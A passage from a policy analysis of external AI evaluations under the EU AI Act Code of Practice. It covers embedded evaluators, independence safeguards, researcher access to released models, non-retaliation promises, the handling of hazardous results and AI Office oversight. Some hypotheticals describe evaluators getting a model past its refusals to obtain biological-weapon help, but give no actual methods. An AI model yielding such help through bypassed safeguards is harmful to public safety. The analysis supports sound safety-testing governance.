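- whether access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term;
- how evaluators could widen the scope during their work, and who would settle disputes about it.

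It asks what evaluators should be entitled to publish, including details of any access the provider refused. It also asks on what grounds and for how long a provider could redact or delay a report, and whether the report should indicate if redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI's pilots already provide answers to most of these questions, but each comes from a contract with one company.

The workshop may also discuss which systemic risks suit embedded evaluation. So far, the evidence is mostly about loss of control, where the company's own use of its models matters most. A specialist testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may learn little from being embedded at the company.

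### What embedding would add to the Code

The Code's access list mainly covers the model and what evaluators need to test it. It does not mention private conversations with staff, attendance at meetings or free use of internal records. Embedded evaluators could also work between full assessments, when the Code does not require outside testing, and could examine models that the company never intends to release.

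However, neither the Code nor the Act requires a provider to embed anyone, and an embedded evaluation would not automatically fulfil a signatory's commitment on external evaluators. That commitment applies to each systemic risk separately, so six weeks spent on deception and manipulation could not replace a test for cyber offence. The Code also calls for *model evaluations*, and an outsider who reads the company's results and interviews its engineers may not have tested the model.

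Embedding evaluators could make it harder to follow the Code's rule that a signatory needs external evaluators' express permission to store or analyse their inputs to the model and its outputs. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies log evaluators' activity and screen material before it leaves the building. If the work counts as an external evaluation under the Code, the contract would have to separate these security records from test data, which is difficult when evaluators use the company's own laptops.

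A provider that hosted embedded evaluators would remain responsible for its duties under Article 55. The evaluators would have no legal power to stop a release, and their presence would not extend the Act to internal-only models it did not already cover.

The Code's requirement that external evaluations use at least state-of-the-art methods could still change evaluators' access. The AI Office wants expert opinions on "state-of-the-art embedded evaluations". If it concluded that nobody could properly assess loss of control from outside the company, a signatory that offered only an API would struggle to defend that choice. That conclusion would be premature while the leading companies are still running pilots on very different terms.

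### Can evaluators stay independent inside a company?

People who spend months in a company's offices may come to see its problems as its employees do. They need the staff's help every day, make friends with them and may want to work there too. The METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic showed that wanting to join the company is a practical concern.

Charnock and colleagues propose rotating evaluators between successive reviews. This limits how close evaluators get to the company's staff, but it also loses some of the knowledge of the company's systems that makes a long stay valuable. METR's three weeks at Anthropic were probably too short for rotation to matter, but it would matter much more under the continuous presence that Amodei has promised.

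A cooling-off period requires evaluators to wait before taking a job with the company they assessed or one of its competitors. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots also include cooling-off periods. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends waiting periods for people who move from AI companies to auditors. A year's delay makes a job offer less tempting during an evaluation, but long waiting periods could drive away some of the few people qualified to do the work.

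Financial pressure is easier to deal with in principle. Transluce refused a fee, so OpenAI cannot punish it by withholding payment. But the two intend to follow the pilot with a more complete evaluation in early 2027, with broader and deeper access whose details are not settled, and Transluce could miss out on this if it upsets OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition on funding would not solve this problem, because a developer could still decline to invite an evaluator whose budget is guaranteed.

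Editorial control protects a report's wording, but it is most valuable when the evaluator can also publish the evidence. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and Apollo can't freely use what employees tell it. Both have the right to disclose these limits, which is still valuable because readers can then discount the conclusions accordingly.

These safeguards address the influence of fees and job offers better than the influence of friendship. The white paper suggests that staff of the evaluation organisation who are not embedded at the company periodically review the findings. This is one of its less demanding ideas, and it may help most with friendship. Embedding several organisations would also help, because they would be less likely to develop the same blind spots.

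Supporters of embedding often point to resident inspectors in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each plant, and the main federal bank regulator keeps a permanent presence at the largest banks. For decades, those inspectors have faced the risk of growing too close to the companies they inspect. But they work for the government and the companies cannot remove them, whereas OpenAI's evaluators are there by agreement.

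The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on embedded evaluators alone, but a weaker reason to keep evaluators outside. Outside evaluators also need the company's goodwill to get their next test, and they have less evidence with which to challenge the company. Of the AI Office's questions, the one about resolving disputes over scope comes closest to the underlying problem. If OpenAI refuses Transluce's request for more access, Transluce can currently appeal only to OpenAI's executives and the Foundation board's committee.

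## Opening released models to outside researchers

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to open a model to outside researchers once it is on the market. This duty is separate from the one in Appendix 3.5 to have outsiders test a model before release, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because of their similar numbering.

Under Measure 3.5 of the text by Samwald and colleagues, signatories carry out post-market monitoring to learn whether a released model's risks may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. To help with this, they give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" free access to the model.

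A model can prove more capable than anyone thought at release, because users find better prompts and connect it to new tools. In its governance framework, OpenAI therefore treats the abilities found in a one-time test as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. OpenAI also thinks that monitoring and other product-level measures may deal with harmful manipulation better than model evaluations before release. If so, researchers' access after release matters most for that risk.

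### What researchers must get

For each systemic risk, the researchers must have access to:

- the marketed version of the model that is most capable with regard to that risk;
- its chains of thought, if available;
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards against that risk, such as the helpful-only version if there is one, and its chains of thought if available.

The most capable version of a model may differ by risk. It might be a coding version when the risk is cyber offence, and a voice assistant when the risk is harmful manipulation. Some companies also offer vetted customers more than they offer the public. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, for example, describes a Trusted Access for Cyber programme for people who defend computer networks. If a version in such a programme counts as available on the market, it could be the one that researchers are entitled to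 test.

This list is shorter than the one for evaluators before release because it leaves out logits, activations and gradients. Measure 3.5 also does not entitle researchers to training data, a computing budget or help from the company's engineers. But the list is firmer. A signatory must provide chains of thought and the helpful-only version before release only "as appropriate", whereas after release it must provide them if it has them, and can mainly decide how many researchers get them and under what conditions.

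"Free" access most likely means access without charge. The word could also mean "unrestricted", but that would not fit well with the signatory's right to impose security measures.

The signatory can provide access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware that it supplies, or by letting anyone download the parameters, as appropriate. A signatory that publishes its parameters gives researchers more access than the list requires, because they can study the activations and fine-tune the model themselves. If it also keeps an unpublished helpful-only version, it must still let some researchers use that version.

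### When the duty falls away

The duty does not apply to risks for which the model is similarly safe or safer. A signatory could therefore close a model to researchers who study cyber offence while keeping it open to those who study manipulation. A model that is exempt from outside testing before release under the similar-model exception will usually be exempt from this duty too, so outsiders might never get special access to it.

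Measure 3.5 has no equivalent of the failed-search exception. A signatory that received no suitable applications would probably have to advertise more widely or relax its criteria. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support.

| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The signatory appoints evaluators who meet the Code's qualifications | The signatory selects applicants under criteria that it publishes |
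| What is given | Access, information, time and other resources for state-of-the-art tests; model internals and the helpful-only version as appropriate | The most capable marketed version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Who pays | The signatory provides the resources and may pay a fee | The signatory provides free access; the Code does not make it fund the research |
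| When it ends | When the evaluation is complete, though a later full assessment may require another | When the signatory retires the model from the market; no set period for each researcher |
| Exceptions | Similar model, failed search | Similar model |
| Use of test data | The signatory needs permission to store or analyse it | The signatory may use results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but needs permission to train on the data |

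A signatory could ask the same evaluators to assess the model both before and after its release, and leave their accounts open. It would still have to publish criteria so that others could apply for access.

### Wide access to one version, narrow access to another

A company may set different researcher numbers, selection criteria and security measures for the marketed version of a model, its chains of thought and the helpful-only version, which has the fewest safeguards. For example, it could admit 200 researchers to the marketed version and ask them only for a research plan and proof of independence. Forty of them could also read the chains of thought after agreeing not to train a rival model on them. Five specialists in biological risk could test the helpful-only version on an offline computer in the company's office.

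With these invented numbers, many people could look for unexpected behaviour in the public product, but very few could get dangerous answers from the helpful-only version. The Code does not specify how many are enough. Five specialists might be too few if they could test only biological risk and the model also posed chemical and cyber risks. Zero could hardly be an "adequate number" if a helpful-only version existed and no exception applied.

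All the researchers must be independent in the Code's sense, but Measure 3.5 does not repeat the expertise and security requirements that apply before release. A doctoral student who had never evaluated a model for a company could therefore be eligible for access to the marketed version, while the company could require years of experience for access to the helpful-only version.

The company still chooses the researchers, a long-standing complaint about research programmes. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) examined six developers and found that they acted as gatekeepers, which let them favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened their business less. Four of the six (OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Anthropic) have since signed the Code. Published criteria would let outsiders object to an unfair rule, but a vague criterion such as "fits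 our research priorities" would leave companies with largely the same discretion. Measure 3.5 also does not require signatories to explain rejections or offer appeals.

### What the company may do with the results

Signatories may access, store and analyse the researchers' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the model, so they could not use the results to plan a new product or prepare an advertising campaign.

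Before release, a company needs permission even to store or analyse the inputs and outputs. Researchers have less protection after release, because the company can then read their transcripts without asking if it does so to deal with systemic risk. Anthropic offers more protection in some cases. Its Transparency Hub, a public overview of its safety practices, describes settings for external evaluations that prevent the storage of content, though only "when eligible".

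Training a model on the researchers' inputs or outputs always requires their express permission, which can delay a fix. If a researcher finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards, the obvious fix is to train the model to refuse it, but a researcher who wants to use the same test on the next model has good reason to withhold permission. The company could then write similar prompts of its own or add a filter.

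### The promise not to retaliate

Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour often do things that a company's terms of use forbid. Signatories therefore promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing models or publishing their findings. The Code does not define this phrase, but it presumably covers lawsuits, threats to sue, and closing or slowing down an evaluator's account.

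The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

1. do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the signatory expressly permits it;
2. do not intentionally access, modify or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law and, if they do access such data, collect only what is necessary, do not spread it and delete it as soon as the law allows;
3. do not deliberately do anything with their access that creates a significant danger to public safety and security;
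4. do not threaten the signatory, users or others in the value chain with what they find, though disclosure under policies and timelines agreed in advance does not count as a threat.

They must also follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which can hold up publication for a limited time.

Suppose a company selects a university researcher to test the helpful-only version for cyber offence. She connects the model to a debugging tool and finds that it can break into a type of server that it had failed to break into in earlier tests. She works only on servers she has set up herself. One of her automated tests accidentally slows the company's service for a few minutes, and another brings up a fragment of a customer's conversation, which she reports and deletes. She follows the disclosure procedure and publishes her results. If the company then closes her account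 and threatens to sue her, it breaks its promise. She met the conditions on disruption and user data because both harms were unintentional and she handled the data properly.

Suppose a second researcher in the same programme tries the attack on a hospital's network without permission, to prove that it works in practice. He has intentionally used his access for something that could endanger patients, so the company may close his account and take him to court. Even if he had met every condition, the promise would bind only the company, so the hospital could still sue him and the police could investigate.

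Tests of biological risk are harder to judge. A researcher may spend weeks trying to get instructions for making a pathogen from the helpful-only version, and a company that disliked the results could call this a significant risk to public safety, even though it provided that version for this kind of test. The condition makes more sense if it covers what researchers do beyond the agreed test, such as passing the instructions on or following them in a laboratory.

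The promise also leaves a company some ways to punish a critic. It could turn down the researcher's next application or stop funding her university, and neither clearly counts as legal or technical retaliation. Software could close her account because too many of her test prompts look dangerous, even if nobody at the company decided to retaliate. A signatory would do best to exempt selected researchers' accounts from such automatic enforcement, or at least to restore closed accounts quickly.

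### Researchers the company never selected

Most people who test a released model use an ordinary account, and the promise probably does not cover them. It applies to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those the signatory has selected, and its conditions mention how evaluators use "their access". An unselected researcher could argue that signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and that closing independent testers' accounts makes systemic risks harder to find. That argument might help in an appeal to the company, but it would be unwise to rely on it when planning a risky test.

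Without the promise, the company's ordinary rules apply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn users it suspects of a violation, or to limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* directs researchers who think they lost an account because of their work to file an appeal, and states that the usage policies still apply.

The situation was similar before the Code. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, described company policies on independent evaluation as inconsistent, opaque and burdensome. Researchers acting in good faith had to wait for approval from unresponsive access programmes or risk losing their accounts. Measure 3.5 improves on this only for people who get into a programme.

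### Who could enforce the promise

The AI Office is the only body with a clear role in enforcing researcher access. Martino Lena notes that the Commission can, through the AI Office, demand documents and request corrective measures. The AI Office could therefore ask a signatory for its selection criteria, its list of applicants or its reasons for closing an account. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026.

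But the promise is in the Code, not the Act. To penalise a company for breaking it, the Commission would probably have to show that the company was no longer assessing and mitigating systemic risk properly under Article 55. A pattern of account closures could support that case more easily than a single closure.

Measure 3.5 gives researchers no complaint procedure and no right to compensation. A selected researcher could ask the company to include the promise in the access agreement, and could then sue for breach of contract if the company broke it. Without that clause, a researcher who was sued could still cite the company's public commitment in defence, but the outcome would depend on the law governing the dispute.

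### Programmes open by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no signatory appears to have publicly presented a programme as its way of complying with Measure 3.5, or published selection criteria for one. This is clearest for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose research programmes offer much less than the Code requires. It is less certain for Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and xAI, which may have programmes that are harder to find.

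OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits through its Researcher Access Program. The credits last a year and work with any publicly available model. Applicants must have an active affiliation with a university or other research organisation, or represent a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and checks that the proposal is relevant and fits the programme's priorities, and that the applicant is genuine.

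These are published criteria of a kind, and the programme might meet part of the duty for the marketed version. However, it was already running in February 2025, five months before the Code was published, and its description does not mention the Code. The programme does not offer a helpful-only version. The credits could also run out quickly. If one attempt at a long task cost $2 (an invented price), $1,000 would pay for ten attempts at each of 50 tasks.

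OpenAI's governance framework says that the company "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, but it gives no criteria for selecting them and no promise against retaliation. The framework is a public summary, so the AI Office may have received more detail, but the selection criteria are supposed to be public.

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program similarly provides free API credits for research on AI safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), but not access to non-public or experimental models. Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* still directed alignment researchers to the programme in September 2026. A separate programme for scientists also excludes non-public and experimental models, and it does not exempt participants from the usage policy. Under that programme, Anthropic takes action whenever an organisation's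 prompts reach certain violation rates. Applying that rule to researchers selected under Measure 3.5 could break the promise against technical retaliation, because a thorough test of biological risk consists largely of prompts that look like violations.

Anthropic also pays people who find flaws in its safeguards and takes reports of safety problems from users. The Code lists both as examples of monitoring methods. It also lists support for scientific study of the model, and free research credits could count as that. But signatories must give evaluators access in addition to using such methods, and can't substitute one for the other.

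Measure 3.5 does not cover outside research on users' conversations, but one project allowed it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes how METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford used a tool designed to protect users' privacy to analyse about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Each group chose its own questions. Anthropic could review the results only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information and anything that might help people violate its policies. Such data can show how people use a model, which tests cannot, but it does not let researchers try a version without safeguards.

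The AI Office has encouraged this kind of analysis. On 17 July 2026, it explained to signatories how studying a model's use after release can support post-market monitoring, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

Signatories could build on existing work to set up a programme under Measure 3.5. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) contains a commitment that a company could copy, to give independent evaluators the required versions for each risk. Anthropic and OpenAI also vet cybersecurity professionals who want fewer restrictions, so they have some experience deciding whom to trust with riskier versions. They may be giving a few evaluators the required access in private, but that would not meet the duty to publish criteria. A signatory whose newest model is clearly more capable than its predecessors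 can't rely on the similar-model exception, and would struggle to explain to the AI Office why researchers have no way to apply.

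## Handling hazardous and confidential results

Several rules, including the disclosure procedure that researchers must follow after release, govern who may learn what an evaluation found. Most of these rules deal with commercial secrets. A finding that a model can help someone make a weapon is harder to handle, because the company and the AI Office need to know enough to act on it, but the details could help an attacker.

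### Commercial secrets, security details and hazardous knowledge

One transcript can contain three kinds of sensitive information, and different clauses apply to each. Commercial secrets, such as a company's training methods, would mostly benefit its rivals if they leaked. Security-sensitive details, such as a prompt that gets past a safety filter, are dangerous until the company fixes the filter. Hazardous knowledge, such as the solution to a problem that was holding up someone trying to make a weapon, stays dangerous whatever the company does to its model.

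| | Commercial secrets | Security-sensitive details | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators before release (Appendix 3.5) | Must agree to protect them if they need access to any | Must have appropriate security protocols | Must have appropriate security protocols; no separate rule |
| AI Office (Article 78) | Must protect trade secrets and confidential business information | Must protect public security interests and keep data secure | Must protect public and national security interests, and classified information |
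| Public summary (Measure 10.2) | Company may remove sensitive commercial information | Company may remove what would weaken its safeguards | No express ground for removal, but the summary need only be high-level |

The entry on evaluators and hazardous knowledge is the weakest. An evaluator who sees no trade secrets does not have to agree to confidentiality, so her own security protocols may be the only protection for the evaluation's most dangerous transcripts.

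A contract can fill this gap by specifying who may open the transcripts, how to send them and when to delete them. Charnock and colleagues list protections from other industries, including encrypted file transfer and giving each person only the files their role requires.

### What the AI Office receives

A Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding a risk. Besides the random samples, it must include any transcript that materially informs that understanding. The Code's text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, makes no exception for dangerous content, so a model's most dangerous answers should reach the AI Office in full. Under Measure 7.7, the signatory can send the report through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies.

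The AI Office may not hear of a finding quickly. A Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market, so a company that abandons a model because of a finding may never have to report the finding. If the finding concerns a released model, the signatory should update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" and send the update within five business days of approving it. The Code sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two to 15 days depending on the harm, but none for reporting a dangerous ability that nobody has misused yet.

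Article 78 of the AI Act governs how regulators handle the information they receive. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, public and national security interests, and classified information. Authorities must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete data they no longer need. Because the article lists public security as a separate ground for confidentiality, a dangerous transcript has clearer legal protection at the AI Office than on the evaluator's computer.

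The Act's confidentiality duties probably do not cover private evaluators, because the European Commission's *Recital 167* page links those duties to trustful cooperation between EU and national authorities. An evaluator hired by a company could still arguably count as someone "involved in the application" of the Act, which would close the gap in Appendix 3.5.

Article 78 does not stop the AI Office from passing on a warning, because its confidentiality duties do not affect authorities' rights to exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. It is unclear whether the UK AI Security Institute could count as a regulator for this purpose, since it has no regulation to enforce.

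Margoni and King (2026) point out that Article 78 makes trade secrecy subject to the exceptions for lawful disclosure and the public interest in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. Calling a dangerous finding a trade secret therefore might not stop the AI Office from disclosing it.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reads Article 78 more pessimistically, arguing that it favours companies because regulators must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", while a company can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality. However, Article 78 applies "strictly necessary" to the data that authorities request, not to what they disclose. The criticism also applies less to signatories of the Code, who have promised to send their Model Reports without commercial redactions.

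### Redactions for national security

Signatories may redact a Model Report only where national security laws that apply to them require it. An informal request from an intelligence agency would not be enough. But the exception isn't limited to European laws. Most of the leading signatories are American, so US law could also require redactions.

This could soon matter for cyber offence. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) creates a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and sharing the results with developers "as appropriate". According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the framework is voluntary, and developers may need to allow for up to 30 days of government access when planning a release.

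If a US company received a classified assessment of its model, US law would probably prevent it from sending the assessment to the EU's AI Office. The company would still have to report its own unclassified tests. The AI Office could therefore know less than the US government about a model on the EU market, and might have trouble telling how much information it lacked.

### Proxy evaluations for classified material

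Secrecy can also prevent a company from running the most realistic test. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A company without access to the classified facts cannot choose the right test questions or check the answers.

Measure 3.2 of the Code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of evaluation methods. The Code does not define them, but the idea is to replace a classified task with an unclassified one that requires similar skills. Experts with security clearance identify the relevant skill, someone builds a substitute task, and the company tests its model on it. The experts can then say whether success on the substitute is a good predictor of success on the real task, without revealing why.

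Anthropic did something similar with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), though to test a filter rather than a model's abilities. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level its staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked the results against the correct labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

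In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic found that real conversations were often more ambiguous than the artificial ones. A smaller share of them were probably worrying, too. The overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that about three quarters of the test prompts were worrying, whereas ordinary users rarely discuss nuclear topics at all.

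A proxy task can misrepresent a model's abilities. A model may pass the proxy but lack a secret fact that the real task requires, or fail because of a difficulty the real task doesn't have. The Code of Practice requires evaluations to be a good guide to behaviour outside the test, and suggests documenting how the test differs from the real world. When the material is classified, the people who know the differences may not be allowed to write them down. An outside evaluator with clearance, such as a government institute, could at least confirm whether the differences are small.

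### The evaluator's report and the public summary

Under Measure 7.4, point 1, a signatory must include any available reports from its external evaluators in the Model Report, without implying endorsement. This lets the AI Office compare the signatory's account with the evaluators' own words. The duty applies only to the extent that the signatory can meet existing confidentiality obligations and let the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

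A company could try to exploit the first condition by signing a contract that makes the report confidential, then citing that contract as its reason for leaving the report out. This would be a weak excuse, since the company can waive confidentiality terms that protect it, and Article 78 would protect the report. The company would still have to report the results. It could avoid attaching a report more simply by asking for a spoken briefing instead of a written report, because then no report would be "available".

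The condition on publication probably only prevents the company from using the Model Report to publish an evaluator's work without consent. The condition limits a duty to attach reports, and it would be odd to create a general right to publish there. It could also mean that evaluators must have control over publication, in which case a contract giving the company a veto would conflict with the Code.

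The public gets much less than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 calls for a summarised Model Report, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The signatory makes that judgement first. It could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has everything. A critic could reply that outside researchers and companies building on the model can't help manage a risk they don't know about. Many companies already publish system cards, so the argument is more likely to be about what a summary leaves out than about whether one is published.

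### The 30-business-day limit

Measure 3.5 limits how long a signatory can delay publication of researchers' findings after release. The disclosure procedure must specify that the signatory cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, from the day it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk.

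The waiting period before publication starts when the company learns of the findings, so a researcher can send the main result early and write the paper while waiting. A researcher who publishes before the period ends may lose the company's promise not to retaliate.

The limit protects the independent external evaluators who receive access from a signatory under Measure 3.5. People who test the model through an ordinary account may benefit indirectly, because the procedure is public and a company may apply it to anyone who reports a flaw, though the Code does not clearly require companies to do so.

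Evaluators who test a model before release have no equivalent protection. Appendix 3.5 doesn't limit how long the company can delay publication of their results, so any limit has to come from their contract.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of such contracts. Evaluators need OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and the excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI to give it. The outputs of unreleased models, and any work based on them, are confidential. A model counts as unreleased if it is still unreleased on the date proposed for publishing the work, so this restriction ends for the version that OpenAI releases. It can continue for a helpful-only version, which the public never gets and which may produce the most alarming results.

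Under one of the excerpted contracts, the duty of confidentiality lasts two years, far longer than 30 business days, and it continues after that for trade secrets. The contracts do not amount to a ban on publication, since several evaluators have published reports after OpenAI reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy.

An evaluator could avoid the problem by applying for access under Measure 3.5 after the model is released and repeating the test on the marketed version. If the company accepted the application, the 30-day limit would apply to the new findings. The evaluator would first have to check that the old contract did not cover those findings.

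### An invented case: help with a biological weapon

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March 2027. On 10 February, a non-profit it appointed to test for biological risk finds that the helpful-only version substantially helps a beginner make a known biological weapon. The release version usually refuses, but the non-profit finds a way past the refusals.

The company needs to know the same day, so the non-profit tells a named contact what kind of help the model gave, how often, and how the testers got past its refusals. The company's engineers will want the transcripts, which the company may not store or analyse without permission. The non-profit lets a small team read a few of them on a secure system, but doesn't let the company train the model on the test questions. The company cannot go ahead with the release unless it judges the risk acceptable, so it strengthens the safeguards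 and the non-profit tests them again.

If the release goes ahead, the AI Office gets the results, the test methods, the key transcripts and a description of the new safeguards and their limits. If the company submits an interim report first, the AI Office would learn by 1 March why the company considers the risk acceptable, but might not get the transcripts until 22 March. If the company cancels the release, it does not have to submit a Model Report, but it would have to update an existing one if the finding undermined its case that a model already on the market is safe.

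An evaluator checking new safeguards needs to know how an earlier evaluator got past the old ones, but may not need the model's answers. Appendix 3.4 supports this by having evaluators receive past results "as appropriate". Evaluators working for other companies have no right to the earlier evaluator's finding. The Code's recitals only encourage companies to share information about risks under agreements that protect sensitive material. A warning that a certain kind of question deserves closer testing could help other companies without revealing the model's answers.

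The public could learn that an outside evaluator found the model gave substantial help with hazardous tasks when tested without safeguards, what the company did about it, and how well the new safeguards worked. Risk tiers make such disclosure easier. OpenAI's framework, for example, publicly defines a tier for models that can help beginners create known biological or chemical threats. A company with a similar scale could report that its model had reached that tier without naming a pathogen or describing a method.

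Now suppose the non-profit missed the flaw and a university researcher with access under Measure 3.5 finds it after release. She tells the company on Monday, 5 April. Ignoring public holidays, the 30 business days end on 17 May. The company fixes the flaw on 23 April but asks her to wait a year before publishing anything.

The company has a good case for withholding the dangerous answers indefinitely, and perhaps the exact prompts if they might work on other models, but little justification for suppressing the conclusion. Once the flaw is fixed, she could report on 17 May that the model gave substantial help and that the company has since repaired the flaw, and leave out the rest. This would add little to the risk.

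### Could a company use the exception to bury bad news?

The exception is easy to abuse because the company decides first whether it applies. Measure 3.5 sets no maximum for the longer delay, does not require the company to give the researcher written reasons or tell the AI Office, and provides no appeal. The worse a finding is, the easier it is to argue that publishing it would increase the risk. The words "such as" also leave room for other reasons, and a company might try to claim trade secrets as one.

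The wording gives the researcher some arguments. A delay must be "exceptionally necessary", and delaying a whole paper is unnecessary if removing two pages would be enough. A "longer timeline" also implies an end date. Embarrassing a company does not increase systemic risk, which the Code aims to reduce. With these arguments, the researcher should prevail against a company that wants to suppress a conclusion after fixing the flaw. The arguments are weaker while the flaw remains, because attackers could learn from the news alone which model to try. A company could therefore justify a longer delay by fixing the flaw slowly.

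The AI Office is the main check on this. The 30-day rule concerns publication, so it does not stop a researcher from privately informing the AI Office, though a confidentiality agreement might. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider report violations anonymously and attach documents. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) includes contractors among the tool's intended users, which probably covers individual staff of a hired evaluator. Researchers who merely have access to a model are less clearly covered. Legal protection for people who use the tool applies from August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

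The tool is for reporting violations of the Act, so a whistleblower would have to explain why hiding the finding is a violation, for example because the company has not addressed the risk. Anonymity may also offer little protection if only four people knew the result.

The AI Office could make the exception harder to abuse by asking signatories to record each extension, with the reason, the material withheld and an end date. It could then compare the record with what the signatory had reported about the same risk. This would not help evaluators who work before release, because a company can withhold their findings under a contract without invoking the exception.

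### Does a fixed limit force dangerous details out?

The limit restricts only the company, so a researcher can leave out the dangerous parts, wait longer or publish nothing. If she posted usable instructions for causing harm, she would probably lose the promise against retaliation. The exception gives the company a further reason to object to such a post, even after the 30 days.

A fixed limit causes difficulty when a flaw takes longer than six weeks to fix. The company can then ask for more time, arguing that publication would help attackers, and this is the situation that best fits the exception. Models that anyone can download are a harder case because the company cannot repair copies people already have. A prompt that defeats their safeguards may work for as long as those copies exist, so there may never be a safe date to publish it. The public still has reason to know that the safeguards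 fail, especially businesses that run the model themselves and could add their own protections.

A researcher and a company may also honestly disagree about whether a detail is dangerous. Measure 3.5 names nobody to settle the question. The company could consult a biosecurity expert whom both sides trust, or agree with researchers on which kinds of detail to leave out. Either would be easier to arrange before a finding than in the last week of the 30 days.

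## How the AI Office checks evaluations and can run its own

The AI Office usually learns about an external evaluation from the Model Report, once the testing is over. If the report leaves doubts, the Commission can question the provider, test the model itself, request changes and impose fines.

### What the Model Report must explain

Under the Code's text by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory that used outside evaluators must explain:

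- why it chose them, based on the Code's qualification criteria (Measure 7.4, point 3);
- what access and other resources they received, and what its own testers received (Measure 7.3, point 1(g));
- how it decided to go ahead with the model, including whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision (Measure 7.2, point 3).

Suppose a signatory hires a security firm to test a new model for cyber offence, and the firm finds nothing alarming. According to the Model Report, the firm had eight business days with an ordinary API, while the signatory's own testers had six weeks and could fine-tune the model. The AI Office could see a problem without repeating any tests, because eight days is well short of the Code's usual 20 and the signatory evidently considered fine-tuning worthwhile. The firm's report and the sample outputs might then show whether the model was unable to do the tasks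 or merely refused them.

The AI Office may have only one account of an external evaluator's access. The Code lets evaluators describe their access directly to the AI Office, but their description replaces the signatory's. If the evaluator and the signatory disagree about what the evaluator asked for and didn't get, the Model Report may not show the disagreement. The evaluator's qualifications should become easier to check once the AI Office finishes its scoring system for evaluators.

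The evaluators' influence on the release is the hardest of these points to judge. The Code does not oblige a signatory to follow an evaluator's advice, so the signatory could write that it considered the findings and did not change its decision. However, Measure 7.2 also requires the signatory to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If an evaluator reported a serious weakness and the justification omits it, the AI Office has good reason to ask why.

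### Requests for information

Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a violation. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends the request.

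In the example, the Commission could ask for the signatory's contract with the security firm, the firm's requests for more access and the signatory's replies. It could also ask for similar records from a company that has not signed the Code. The request matters more in that case because the company has not promised to send a Model Report.

Article 91 is addressed to the provider, so the Commission cannot use it to make the security firm answer. The firm could volunteer information, but its contract might discourage that.

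The Act expressly makes a misleading answer to an Article 91 request punishable, while a signatory sends its Model Report under a voluntary code. The AI Office therefore has reason to ask again in a formal request if it doubts a signatory's description of its evaluators' access. In *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to prepare for formal requests by assigning responsibility for replies and checking their accuracy.

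### When the Commission can test a model itself

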